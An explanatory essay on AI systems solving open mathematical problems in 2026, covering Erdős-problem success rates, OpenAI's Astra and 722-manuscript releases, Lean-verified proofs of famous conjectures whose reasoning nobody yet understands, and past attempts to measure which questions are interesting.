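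By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems from open to solved since October, mostly through literature searches. Scientific American reported at least two cases in which a language model had found an original proof with little human input. Quanta Magazine counts 111 changes from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some of them also rediscoveries. The pace rose from five or six problems a month to about 25, but most of the increase came from better searching. Finding an old answer shortens the list of open problems but doesn't reduce the number that are unsolved, which was already smaller than the list showed.

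Some of the old answers were in unlikely places. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 had appeared on the 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Literature search still mattered after the winter. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied the community's record of AI contributions up to the end of June and found more entries for literature searches than for solutions by AI alone.

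Even when a solution is new, it can be unclear whether the problem counts as solved. Bloom says in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026) that for many problems this is somewhat "a matter of taste". For example, a proof may cover all sufficiently large integers but leave a finite calculation that nobody has done.

### Success rates

We can learn little about a system from the number of problems it solved unless we also know how many it tried. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's database listed as open. The team reported new solutions to four and old solutions to nine. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since it mixes discoveries with rediscoveries and nobody had checked that all 700 were really open. The same month, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported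 that a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1–2%, with most of the successes on easier problems.

AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, searches for formal proofs. A language model writes proof steps in Lean and uses any error messages in its next attempt. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* explains that, in the full version of the system, many copies of the model share a population of unfinished proofs, and other models guide the search by rating the proofs for plausibility and novelty.

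In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. These counts are of formal statements, and some problems have several. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. For Problem 138, the system settled only a variant.

The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 9%. A few months later, *OEIS Open* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on the same 492. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 30% with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Machines are getting through these conjectures quickly, but perhaps few of them are recognized problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe their mathematical significance as uncertain.

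FrontierMath Erdős is a better test because Bloom chose its problems for their interest and difficulty. He picked 68 conjectures from the 652 open Erdős problems. A person's solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. In the benchmark run reported in September 2026, five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 and the other four resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to 5, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

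Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 important problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of results from OpenAI. The 17 include 12 that Astra couldn't resolve and that were solved within weeks of its attempts. Astra's results had suggested that most of the 68 would last for some time, since it resolved only five and its 172 completed attempts on 56 of the others failed.

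Bloom's database recorded only 11 new solutions of any kind between August and 17 October, which suggests it was out of date. Willems notes that its dates show when somebody updated an entry, and that a Lean proof may appear there before a problem's status changes. So the figure of 645 open problems is probably too high.

### OpenAI's ten advances

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection from problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI made the selection itself, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company hadn't said how many problems the model had tried without success.

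Three of the ten results solved Erdős problems. Others came from very different areas, including the first improvement since 1978 to a limit on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). That result tightened the limit but left the exact answer unknown, so it didn't reduce the number of open problems.

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that the accompanying Lean files contain no unproven steps. This is strong evidence that the formal theorems are correct, but without knowing how many problems the model failed to solve, we can't estimate from the ten successes what share of such problems it could solve.

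### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate either, because one family may cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it considered minor. Andrew Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

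It is also unclear whether humans posed all the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these questions, and OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, some of the 372 families did not use up any human-posed problems, and their answers had no recognized problem to borrow significance from.

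Checking has been slow. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two. It revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. In late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted said the release contained solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group didn't endorse them.

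The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. This is one expert's view of a small part of the release, but it is a reason not to subtract 372 from the number of problems that mathematicians care about.

The release included solutions to many of the problems Bloom had chosen. He chose them before knowing which ones machines would solve, so this is the best evidence so far that machines are using up important, precise conjectures.

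### The argument for exhaustion

The case for expecting recognized problems to run out has three premises:

1. Machines and people solve problems faster than people pose them.
2. A new question gains standing only after people have tried to answer it and failed.
3. Machines answer new questions before that can happen.

Therefore, the old problems will disappear and no new ones will gain the standing to replace them.

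Premise 1 certainly holds for Erdős's own problems, since he can't pose any more. Nobody has counted the new questions in mathematics as a whole, but there is some reason to expect posing to fall behind solving. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. If machines speed up the proofs and leave people to find the statements, the stock of unsolved problems will shrink.

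The stock of open problems need not shrink to nothing. Suppose 600 problems are open, and each year machines solve half of the open problems and people then add 100 new ones. The stock falls to 400 after one year, 300 after two and 250 after three. It approaches 200, where machines solve 100 problems a year and people add 100. Faster machines would lower this level, but even if they solved every open problem each year, the 100 added afterward would remain.

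If machines solved half the problems each year, half of the final stock of 200 would be less than a year old. The argument for exhaustion therefore depends on whether new problems can count as recognized, and under premise 2 they cannot.

Failed attempts are evidence of a problem's significance, and they give other mathematicians time to discover connections with their own work. But people can also have evidence before anyone tries to solve the problem. For example, if a conjecture would settle a question about primes, a number theorist can see why it matters as soon as someone states it.

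First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, shows that a question can be worth answering even if nobody has publicly tried and failed to answer it. Its organizers collect problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and that the contributors have solved but not published. The contributors wanted the answers for their own work. Such questions may be less significant than a famous conjecture, but premise 2 is too strong if it implies that they have no significance.

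Mathematicians can also judge a problem before anyone solves it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that its Open Problems set has several tiers of significance based on mathematicians' judgements. These judgements may be wrong, as Hilbert's warning about judging problems in advance suggests, but a record of failed attempts can also mislead.

Machines' failures might partly replace human failures as evidence that a problem is hard. If several strong systems attempt a new question and all fail, mathematicians learn within days that it is probably not routine. But this evidence can go out of date quickly. The 12 conjectures that were resolved soon after Astra's attempts had looked difficult for only a few weeks.

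Premise 3 is already plausible for many of the smaller questions that come up in research. In the second round of First Proof, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one solution with a passing grade. Someone who posed a question like these today could often get an answer from an AI system before a colleague had tried it.

For harder questions, the premise was mostly false in September 2026, when Astra failed on 66 of Bloom's 68 conjectures at the fixed budget. The 17 solutions by late October make it more plausible, although most of the 68 were still open. Machines could also draw on decades of human work on these problems. A new question of the same difficulty might take them longer, since nobody would have developed partial results or suitable methods for it.

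### Where new problems could come from

Answering one question often raises another, as with Astra's disproof of Erdős Problem 1. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of $n$ numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. He called this "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931, when he was 18.

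The best earlier construction brought the largest member down to about 22% of $2^n$. Astra proved that this fraction can be made as small as we like by taking $n$ large enough. The proof doesn't give the $n$ needed for a given fraction, and the known lower bound still allows the fraction to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The disproof removed one precise conjecture, and the natural next question is how quickly the fraction shrinks, which mathematicians can work on by trying to improve the two bounds.

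Mathematicians can also pose a narrower version of a question that a counterexample has settled. For example, the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers, but the version for whole numbers was still open when Bloom chose it for his 68. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), François Charton, an AI engineer at the company AxiomMath, says he expects mathematicians to keep moving on to the next set of questions as machines automate more tasks, as they did with previous tools. But mathematicians who used symbolic algebra programs, one of his examples, still had to answer the follow-up questions themselves, whereas current AI systems can attempt those questions too.

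The hardest problems may also last much longer than the recent solution rate suggests. A quarter of Bloom's 68 problems were solved in about three months. If a quarter of the remaining problems were solved every three months, about 22 would be left after a year and 7 after two. But the first ones solved were probably the easiest for machines, so the rate may drop, though better models could raise it. Astra's 172 failed attempts show how misleading it can be to judge the rate from a single model.

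Other sciences supply problems too. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) draws on a decade of conversations with biologists, physicists and computer scientists, and says that many of the biologists' questions need new mathematics. Studying how gene frequencies drift over time helped motivate new kinds of random process, and knot theory helped explain how enzymes untangle DNA.

Questions from other fields usually start as open-ended aims. A biologist may want to understand complicated data that change over time, without knowing what kind of theorem would help. Mathematicians then have to find useful definitions before they can state a conjecture or write an evaluator. These questions will probably not run out, but they may produce checkable problems slowly.

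Machines had made little progress on such aims by May 2026, when Charton said that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Bloom knew of nothing interesting that AI had done in category theory, an abstract field that connects different parts of mathematics. Both remarks predate OpenAI's larger releases. Sellke, by then at OpenAI, also expected people to go on choosing the problems for a while, as he told Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

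A shortage could also arise if mathematicians keep good problems to themselves. Auffinger reports that some colleagues no longer intend to post their papers on the main preprint server, and that he now advises students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. They fear that someone with an AI system could quickly carry out a strategy they had only outlined. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. If many people react like this, outsiders will have fewer recognized problems to search on, even if mathematicians think of as many questions as before.

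### The missing figures

To test premise 1, someone would have to count how many precisely stated new questions that experts consider worth answering appear each year, and how many such questions people and machines settle. Experts should judge each question when it first appears, because an answer could change their minds about its importance. The count would also need to cover many fields. Erdős problems can't provide this count, since almost all the new entries on Bloom's list are old questions.

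Measuring the time between a question's first appearance and its first correct answer would test premise 3. If the median were several years, people would have plenty of time to work on new questions. If it fell to a few days, experts could still judge how valuable those questions were, but without a long record of failed attempts to guide them. Comparing their first opinions with how much other mathematicians later used the answers would show whether experts can judge this reliably, and so whether premise 2 is true.

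The most useful figures missing from OpenAI's October release are how many of the roughly 4,000 problems came from people, how many of those had previously appeared in print, and how many the model failed to solve. The 51 conjectures still open in Bloom's set at the end of October can show whether some problems will stay hard for models. If stronger models with larger budgets make little progress on them over the next few years, the supply of precise conjectures will last much longer than the results from autumn 2026 suggested.

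## Whether an answer nobody understands inherits the importance of its question

Solving a recognized open problem may not give people what they wanted from it. Premise 4 of the inheritance argument is that the answer delivers what people asked the question for. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs about several of the most famous problems in mathematics, and hardly anyone could explain why the statements they proved were true. These results are a good test of premise 4 because nobody doubts that the problems were significant.

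### Solving as a tool and a proxy

In an open letter about AI published on 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, conceptual understanding. Tao, one of the 25, posted the letter on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

A problem is a tool if working on it leads people to new ideas, and a proxy if a solution shows that somebody has had them. According to the letter, solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify these, ideally until a textbook could explain them to students. Written out, the argument against premise 4 is:

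1. People value the solution of a famous problem largely for the understanding they expect it to bring.
2. Solutions used to bring that understanding, because nobody could find one without new ideas.
3. An AI system can produce a correct solution that nobody understands.

Therefore, such a solution has only part of the importance of its problem.

The argument doesn't apply to every AI result. Mathematicians read the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, simplified it and reused its method within weeks.

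Henry Cohn defends the first premise at more length in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He argues that people can't separate useful answers from understanding, because without understanding they don't know which question to ask. He also describes a list of open problems as an invitation. Those who pose the problems give others good ideas for research, and in return, a solver helps people absorb the solution and poses further problems. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and he considers himself better off because her solution opened up work he could join. On this view, a solver who publishes an answer nobody can follow has done only part of the job.

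In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) rejects the first premise as a general claim. The problem-solvers he once contrasted with theory-builders see understanding as a means to a solution. He is one of them, and he didn't want to tell the others that their attitude was wrong. But problem-solvers usually want to find the solutions themselves, so a machine's answer may not give them what they wanted either.

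Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at differences. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 1, 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 6, 12 and 18, which differ by 6 each time. He found that taking differences of $n$th powers repeatedly always leads to the constant $n!$. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he later understood difference sequences much better than he would have otherwise. No published solution, by a person or a machine, can pass on that benefit, though a machine's success could reduce it by discouraging people from trying.

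### Navier–Stokes and Hodge

On 8 September, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, that a fluid's motion can break down when an outside force acts on it. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours.

The Lean proof is strong evidence that the result is correct. In November, Kit Yates still wrote in Live Science that it remained to be seen whether the result would stand up, but he didn't point to any fault.

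Its explanatory value is more doubtful. The 166-page paper contains little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, presents the problem as a challenge to make progress towards a theory of the equations, and few people can build on a proof of breakdown that they can't follow.

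In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed that the equations can break down without any outside force. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that this would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. It would also answer the version of the question that many people had in mind.

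The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, describes which features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller pieces that polynomial equations also define. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October included a proof of a special case. According to the Russian news site aif.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that this proof had made his own work easier, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it yet. The site mentions no formal check of the proof, and fewer than half of the main results in the release had Lean proofs by late November, so this result may be less certain than the Navier–Stokes one.

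Kim could use the statement without understanding its proof, so the answer gave him at least part of what he needed. Someone who hoped the proof would show why the whole conjecture should be true has gained nothing from it so far. If Kim relies on the result before anyone has checked it thoroughly, a mistake in the proof could invalidate his own work.

### What Lean settled about the Riemann hypothesis

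On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof itself was a Lean archive of about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

The series has a finite sum only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the primes can stray from a regular pattern.

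Lean can confirm that the archive proves a particular formal theorem, but people have to decide whether that theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose somebody had formalized the zeta function using only its series, with $s$ restricted to real parts greater than 1. The function has no zeros there, so the statement that all its zeros have real part 1/2 would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

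The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explained why their members had ruled out this kind of fault. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It was in Mathlib before Alpöge announced his proof, so nobody had to decide afterwards what the question meant, unlike with Erdős Problem 728.

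Dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. A false proof would get through only if a bug affected all of them in the same way, which is very unlikely.

This certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a larger family of functions. Large parts of number theory depend on the generalized version. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that two shorter versions of the proof, which Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published on 25 November, also cover the generalized hypothesis. A day later, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo,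 finished checking the shorter of the two with software tools, which found no errors.

Lean does not explain why the hypothesis is true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

But Alpöge has given at least an outline. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which involves counting solutions of equations in remainders. For example, if $x$ and $y$ run from 0 to 6, there are 11 pairs for which $y^2$ and $x^3 + 1$ leave the same remainder after division by 7. The expected count is about 7, one pair for each $x$, and by the theorem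 the actual count can differ from 7 by at most $2\sqrt7$, or about 5.3.

Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts at least $m$ times, there are at most $d/m$ solutions. Derivatives show how often a zero repeats, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says that he replaced derivatives with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

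He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that James Maynard, one of the letter's signatories, thought no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so verification in Lean alone would not be enough.

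### The Jacobian conjecture and Hadamard matrices

A machine's answer can be easy or hard to learn from, as two earlier results announced by the same person show. Geordie Williamson contrasted these results, both from Alpöge in the summer of 2026, according to the Greek news site ot.gr, which cites a Guardian article. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after a weekend of work with AI. Mathematicians quickly understood it and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later, Alpöge announced a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how it had been achieved.

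The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it. The Jacobian measures how much a map stretches a small region around each point. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$ has a Jacobian of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2, y)$ undoes it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* says the counterexample Claude Fable found was in higher dimensions.

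A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture over the complex numbers has to send two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone with the formulas can check this and calculate the Jacobian. They can also change the formulas and see what goes wrong, which makes the counterexample a good starting point for an explanation.

A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a small one. A program can easily check such an array, but the check doesn't show why the array exists or how to find the next one. Williamson's complaint was about how the advance had been made, which isn't quite the same as why it works. If Alpöge described the search, people might be able to repeat it and still see no pattern in the result, as with the irregular records in other problems.

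### What the truth is worth by itself

Supporters of AI mathematics can reply that a true statement is useful even if nobody understands its proof. The Riemann hypothesis is the best example, because mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that assume it. In 1976, for instance, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard estimate by less than

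$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards. For $x = 10^{40}$, far beyond any count that people have made, the estimate is about $10^{38}$ and the error is less than $4 \times 10^{20}$. Roughly the first 17 digits of the estimate are therefore correct. This now follows without any assumption, and nobody needs to read 17 million lines to use it.

But most people who used such theorems already believed the hypothesis. Pagel notes that almost nobody thought it was false, and that computers had verified it in the first 12 trillion relevant cases. A proof makes a strong expectation certain, which matters for rigour but changes few mathematicians' beliefs about the primes.

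An answer nobody understands can matter more when it contradicts what people believed. In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size. Computer scientists have used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. If the disproof is correct, those arguments lose their support, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis failed.

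Even for the Riemann hypothesis, some of the expected benefits depend on understanding the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, as saying that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Stepanov's theorem belongs to one of these branches, and mathematicians have long hoped to carry such results over to whole numbers. They could know that both Stepanov's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are true and still not know how to carry over other results.

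### Opaque proofs by people

People have also produced proofs that nobody could take in as a whole, as Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). His main example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry. Its proof took decades and covers thousands of pages. Nguyen agrees with the signatories that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he expects the idea of understanding to change, with groups of mathematicians interpreting AI proofs together.

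Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is an even closer precedent, because part of it was too long to check by hand. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Other mathematicians later reduced the list to 633 but still needed a computer to check it.

These precedents show that mathematicians can accept a theorem without any one person following the whole proof. They are weaker evidence that such a proof provides the understanding people wanted. For the four-colour theorem, people understood the plan of the proof and left a long list of cases to the machine. In the classification, specialists understood the separate parts they had written. When Alpöge released his archive, even he couldn't reliably explain parts of it, so people had less to build on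 than in either precedent.

Cohn's example of an impenetrable human proof is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Cohn argues that even if the proof is valid, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for because other mathematicians can't fully understand it. Mochizuki had a strong reason to explain it, because people wouldn't accept a proof they couldn't follow. Lean weakens that incentive by letting mathematicians establish that a proof is correct first and explain it later.

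### Explanations that come later

According to Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna*, Daniel Litt thinks the origin of a proof doesn't matter as long as people come to understand it, and that mathematicians should be delighted if an AI system can solve a problem for the price of a good dinner. His view accepts the signatories' goal but denies that the solver has to provide the understanding.

The first weeks after the Riemann announcement give this reply some support. Of the two versions that Sernau and his colleagues released after five days, the more readable one has about 300,000 lines and the more compact one about 76,000. At one line a second, the compact version would take less than three working days to read instead of 590. Most of the original length therefore had nothing to do with the difficulty of the argument. (Many reports also said that a written version would take more than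 250,000 pages, but on 23 November Alpöge said this had been a joke.)

Shorter code can still be very hard to learn from. Rubinstein is trying to rewrite the proof so that mathematicians can read it, with help from several AI systems. His second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and incomplete, because some intermediate results still lack a proof that people can readily understand. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that people need to make AI proofs clearer, according to ot.gr. She also says that the ideas in the ones she has examined are buried, which implies that there are ideas to recover.

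Cohn thinks the rewards for this work are poor. He describes going through a typical AI proof as slow and unpleasant, and says mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even to someone who understands it better than its discoverer. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly. The Riemann hypothesis will attract people anyway, and Maynard has said that its proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. Few of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts offer a comparable reward, so some may contain good ideas that nobody extracts.

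## How a machine could judge which questions matter

Anyone faced with 722 machine-written manuscripts has to decide which to read first, and a system that poses its own questions has to decide which to work on. To rank questions that no person has chosen, the system needs an interestingness measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains why a good one is hard to find. People can define success in advance for a system that plays a game or tries to prove a given theorem, but a system that has to come up with both the question and the answer needs a reward of its own. Rewarding it for reaching anything new is the simplest choice and works for exploring a maze, but in mathematics it would reward an endless supply of trivial sums.

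The paper also suggests picking a natural class of problems, such as solving equations, and rewarding a system for its ability to solve them. People would still have to choose the class, but not each separate question.

### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM (Automated Mathematician) explored elementary set theory and number theory with 243 rules of thumb. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, explains that these rules rated a concept by factors such as its number of examples and its links to concepts already rated highly. AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next, and rediscovered the prime numbers.

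Counting examples gives only limited help in finding the primes. Among the whole numbers up to 30, one has exactly one divisor, ten (the primes) have exactly two, and three have exactly three. Of these three concepts, a rule that favours those with many examples would pick the primes. But nine numbers have exactly four divisors (6, 8, 10, 14, 15, 21, 22, 26 and 27), and the rule hardly distinguishes this much less important concept from the primes.

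Lenat's later program EURISKO could also create, change and rate its own rules, for instance by narrowing a rule that had often worked. The difficulty remains, because rating a rule still requires judging whether it has led to interesting concepts.

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti in 1986 to propose conjectures about graphs. It kept a conjecture only if earlier ones didn't imply it. For example, if it already had the upper bound $n/2$ on the matching number of a graph with $n$ vertices, it would discard the weaker bound $n-1$. Ghebleh and colleagues report that some of Graffiti's conjectures attracted well-known graph theorists, and that AutoGraphiX refuted some of them. The filter removes repetition, but a conjecture that doesn't follow from earlier ones can still be unimportant, so mathematicians had to do the rest of the selection themselves.

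Simon Colton's HR, from around 2000, scored concepts by several criteria at once. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, give formulas for five of them:

- Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept.
- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to construct the concept.
- Parsimony is 1 divided by the size of an example, so it favours concepts with few inputs.
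- Productivity is the share of concepts that the program built from this one.
- Novelty depends on how many concepts have exactly the same examples.

These criteria can easily rank an empty concept above a good one. Eight of the numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, so primality has an applicability of 0.4. The property of being equal to itself holds for all 20, so its applicability is 1. It also scores higher on comprehensibility because it takes fewer steps to construct, and the two tie on parsimony because both have a single input.

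### Learning a measure from a textbook

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested HR's criteria in FERMAT, an environment that extends HR's way of building theories. A program in FERMAT starts with a few concepts and combines them. For example, one rule turns "$y = x \times z$" into "there is a $z$ with $y = x \times z$", which means that $x$ divides $y$. Another counts the objects that satisfy a condition, which turns divisibility into the number of divisors. Other rules propose conjectures, such as that one property implies another, and an automatic prover tries to settle them.

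To score a measure, the researchers let it guide this process for a minute at a time and counted how many items the process reached on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. They made a similar list of 67 items for a finite field with 27 elements.

They then used FunSearch to look for better measures. The functions it evolves here give priorities to concepts instead of points, and a function's score is the number of listed items it leads to. The researchers also built a variant, EvoAbstract, in which a language model periodically extracts useful subroutines from the best functions for later ones to reuse. The averages per one-minute run were:

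| Measure guiding the search | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

HR's criteria mostly did little better than random choice. Comprehensibility was the exception, but since it favours whatever takes few steps to build, it can't lead far on its own. (Novelty did about as badly as random choice, but the printed formula gives higher scores to concepts that share their examples with many others. If the researchers used it in that form, this was not a fair test of novelty.)

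The evolved measures were clearly better, at least when the program started from arithmetic, but EvoAbstract's results from that starting point varied widely from run to run, and 24 items is only 13% of the list. The program discovered powers and primality, but by the time it reached primality it had accumulated so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with primality. It also had difficulty finding the conjectures on the list.

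### Theorems that shorten mathematics

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes a way to measure a theorem's usefulness without a list of problems chosen by humans. It compares a library of theorems to a compressed file. A good library is short, yet many provable statements follow from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it lets many more statements be proved in a few steps without making the library much longer.

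This handles the theorems about squares that Kit Yates imagined a machine proving in bulk. Each one follows in a single step from $(dk)^2 = d^2k^2$, so once a library contains that line, adding any of them makes the library longer and saves almost nothing. Joining the first hundred into one theorem with "and" doesn't help, because the combined statement is as long as the list.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because it refers to all provable statements. Bengio and Whitammer, whose essay reports no experiments, suggest that counting how often proofs use a theorem may be a good enough substitute. But that count is only available after the theorem has been proved, too late to help someone decide what to prove. For unproved statements, they suggest using uncertainty. If a system gives a statement a 50% chance of being true, the answer provides an average of one bit of information.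 At 99%, the average is only 0.08 bits.

Uncertainty alone would be a bad guide. A system that shared most mathematicians' confidence in the Riemann hypothesis would give it a low score, but would give a full bit to the question of whether the $10^{100}$th binary digit of $\pi$ is 1. Compression would rule out the question about $\pi$, since almost nothing follows from the answer, but applying it to an unproved statement would require estimating what would follow if the statement were true.

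Simpler measures in the same spirit use the proof. Gangloff describes one by Patel and colleagues, which divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. When the ratio is high, others can use the result of a long argument by citing a short statement. However, the ratio is an imperfect guide to significance, because a routine calculation can also have a long proof, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

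### Conjecturing and proving together

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues tried to do without a measure of interest. They built a system that makes conjectures about data and is rewarded when it can prove them, then tested whether an important concept would emerge.

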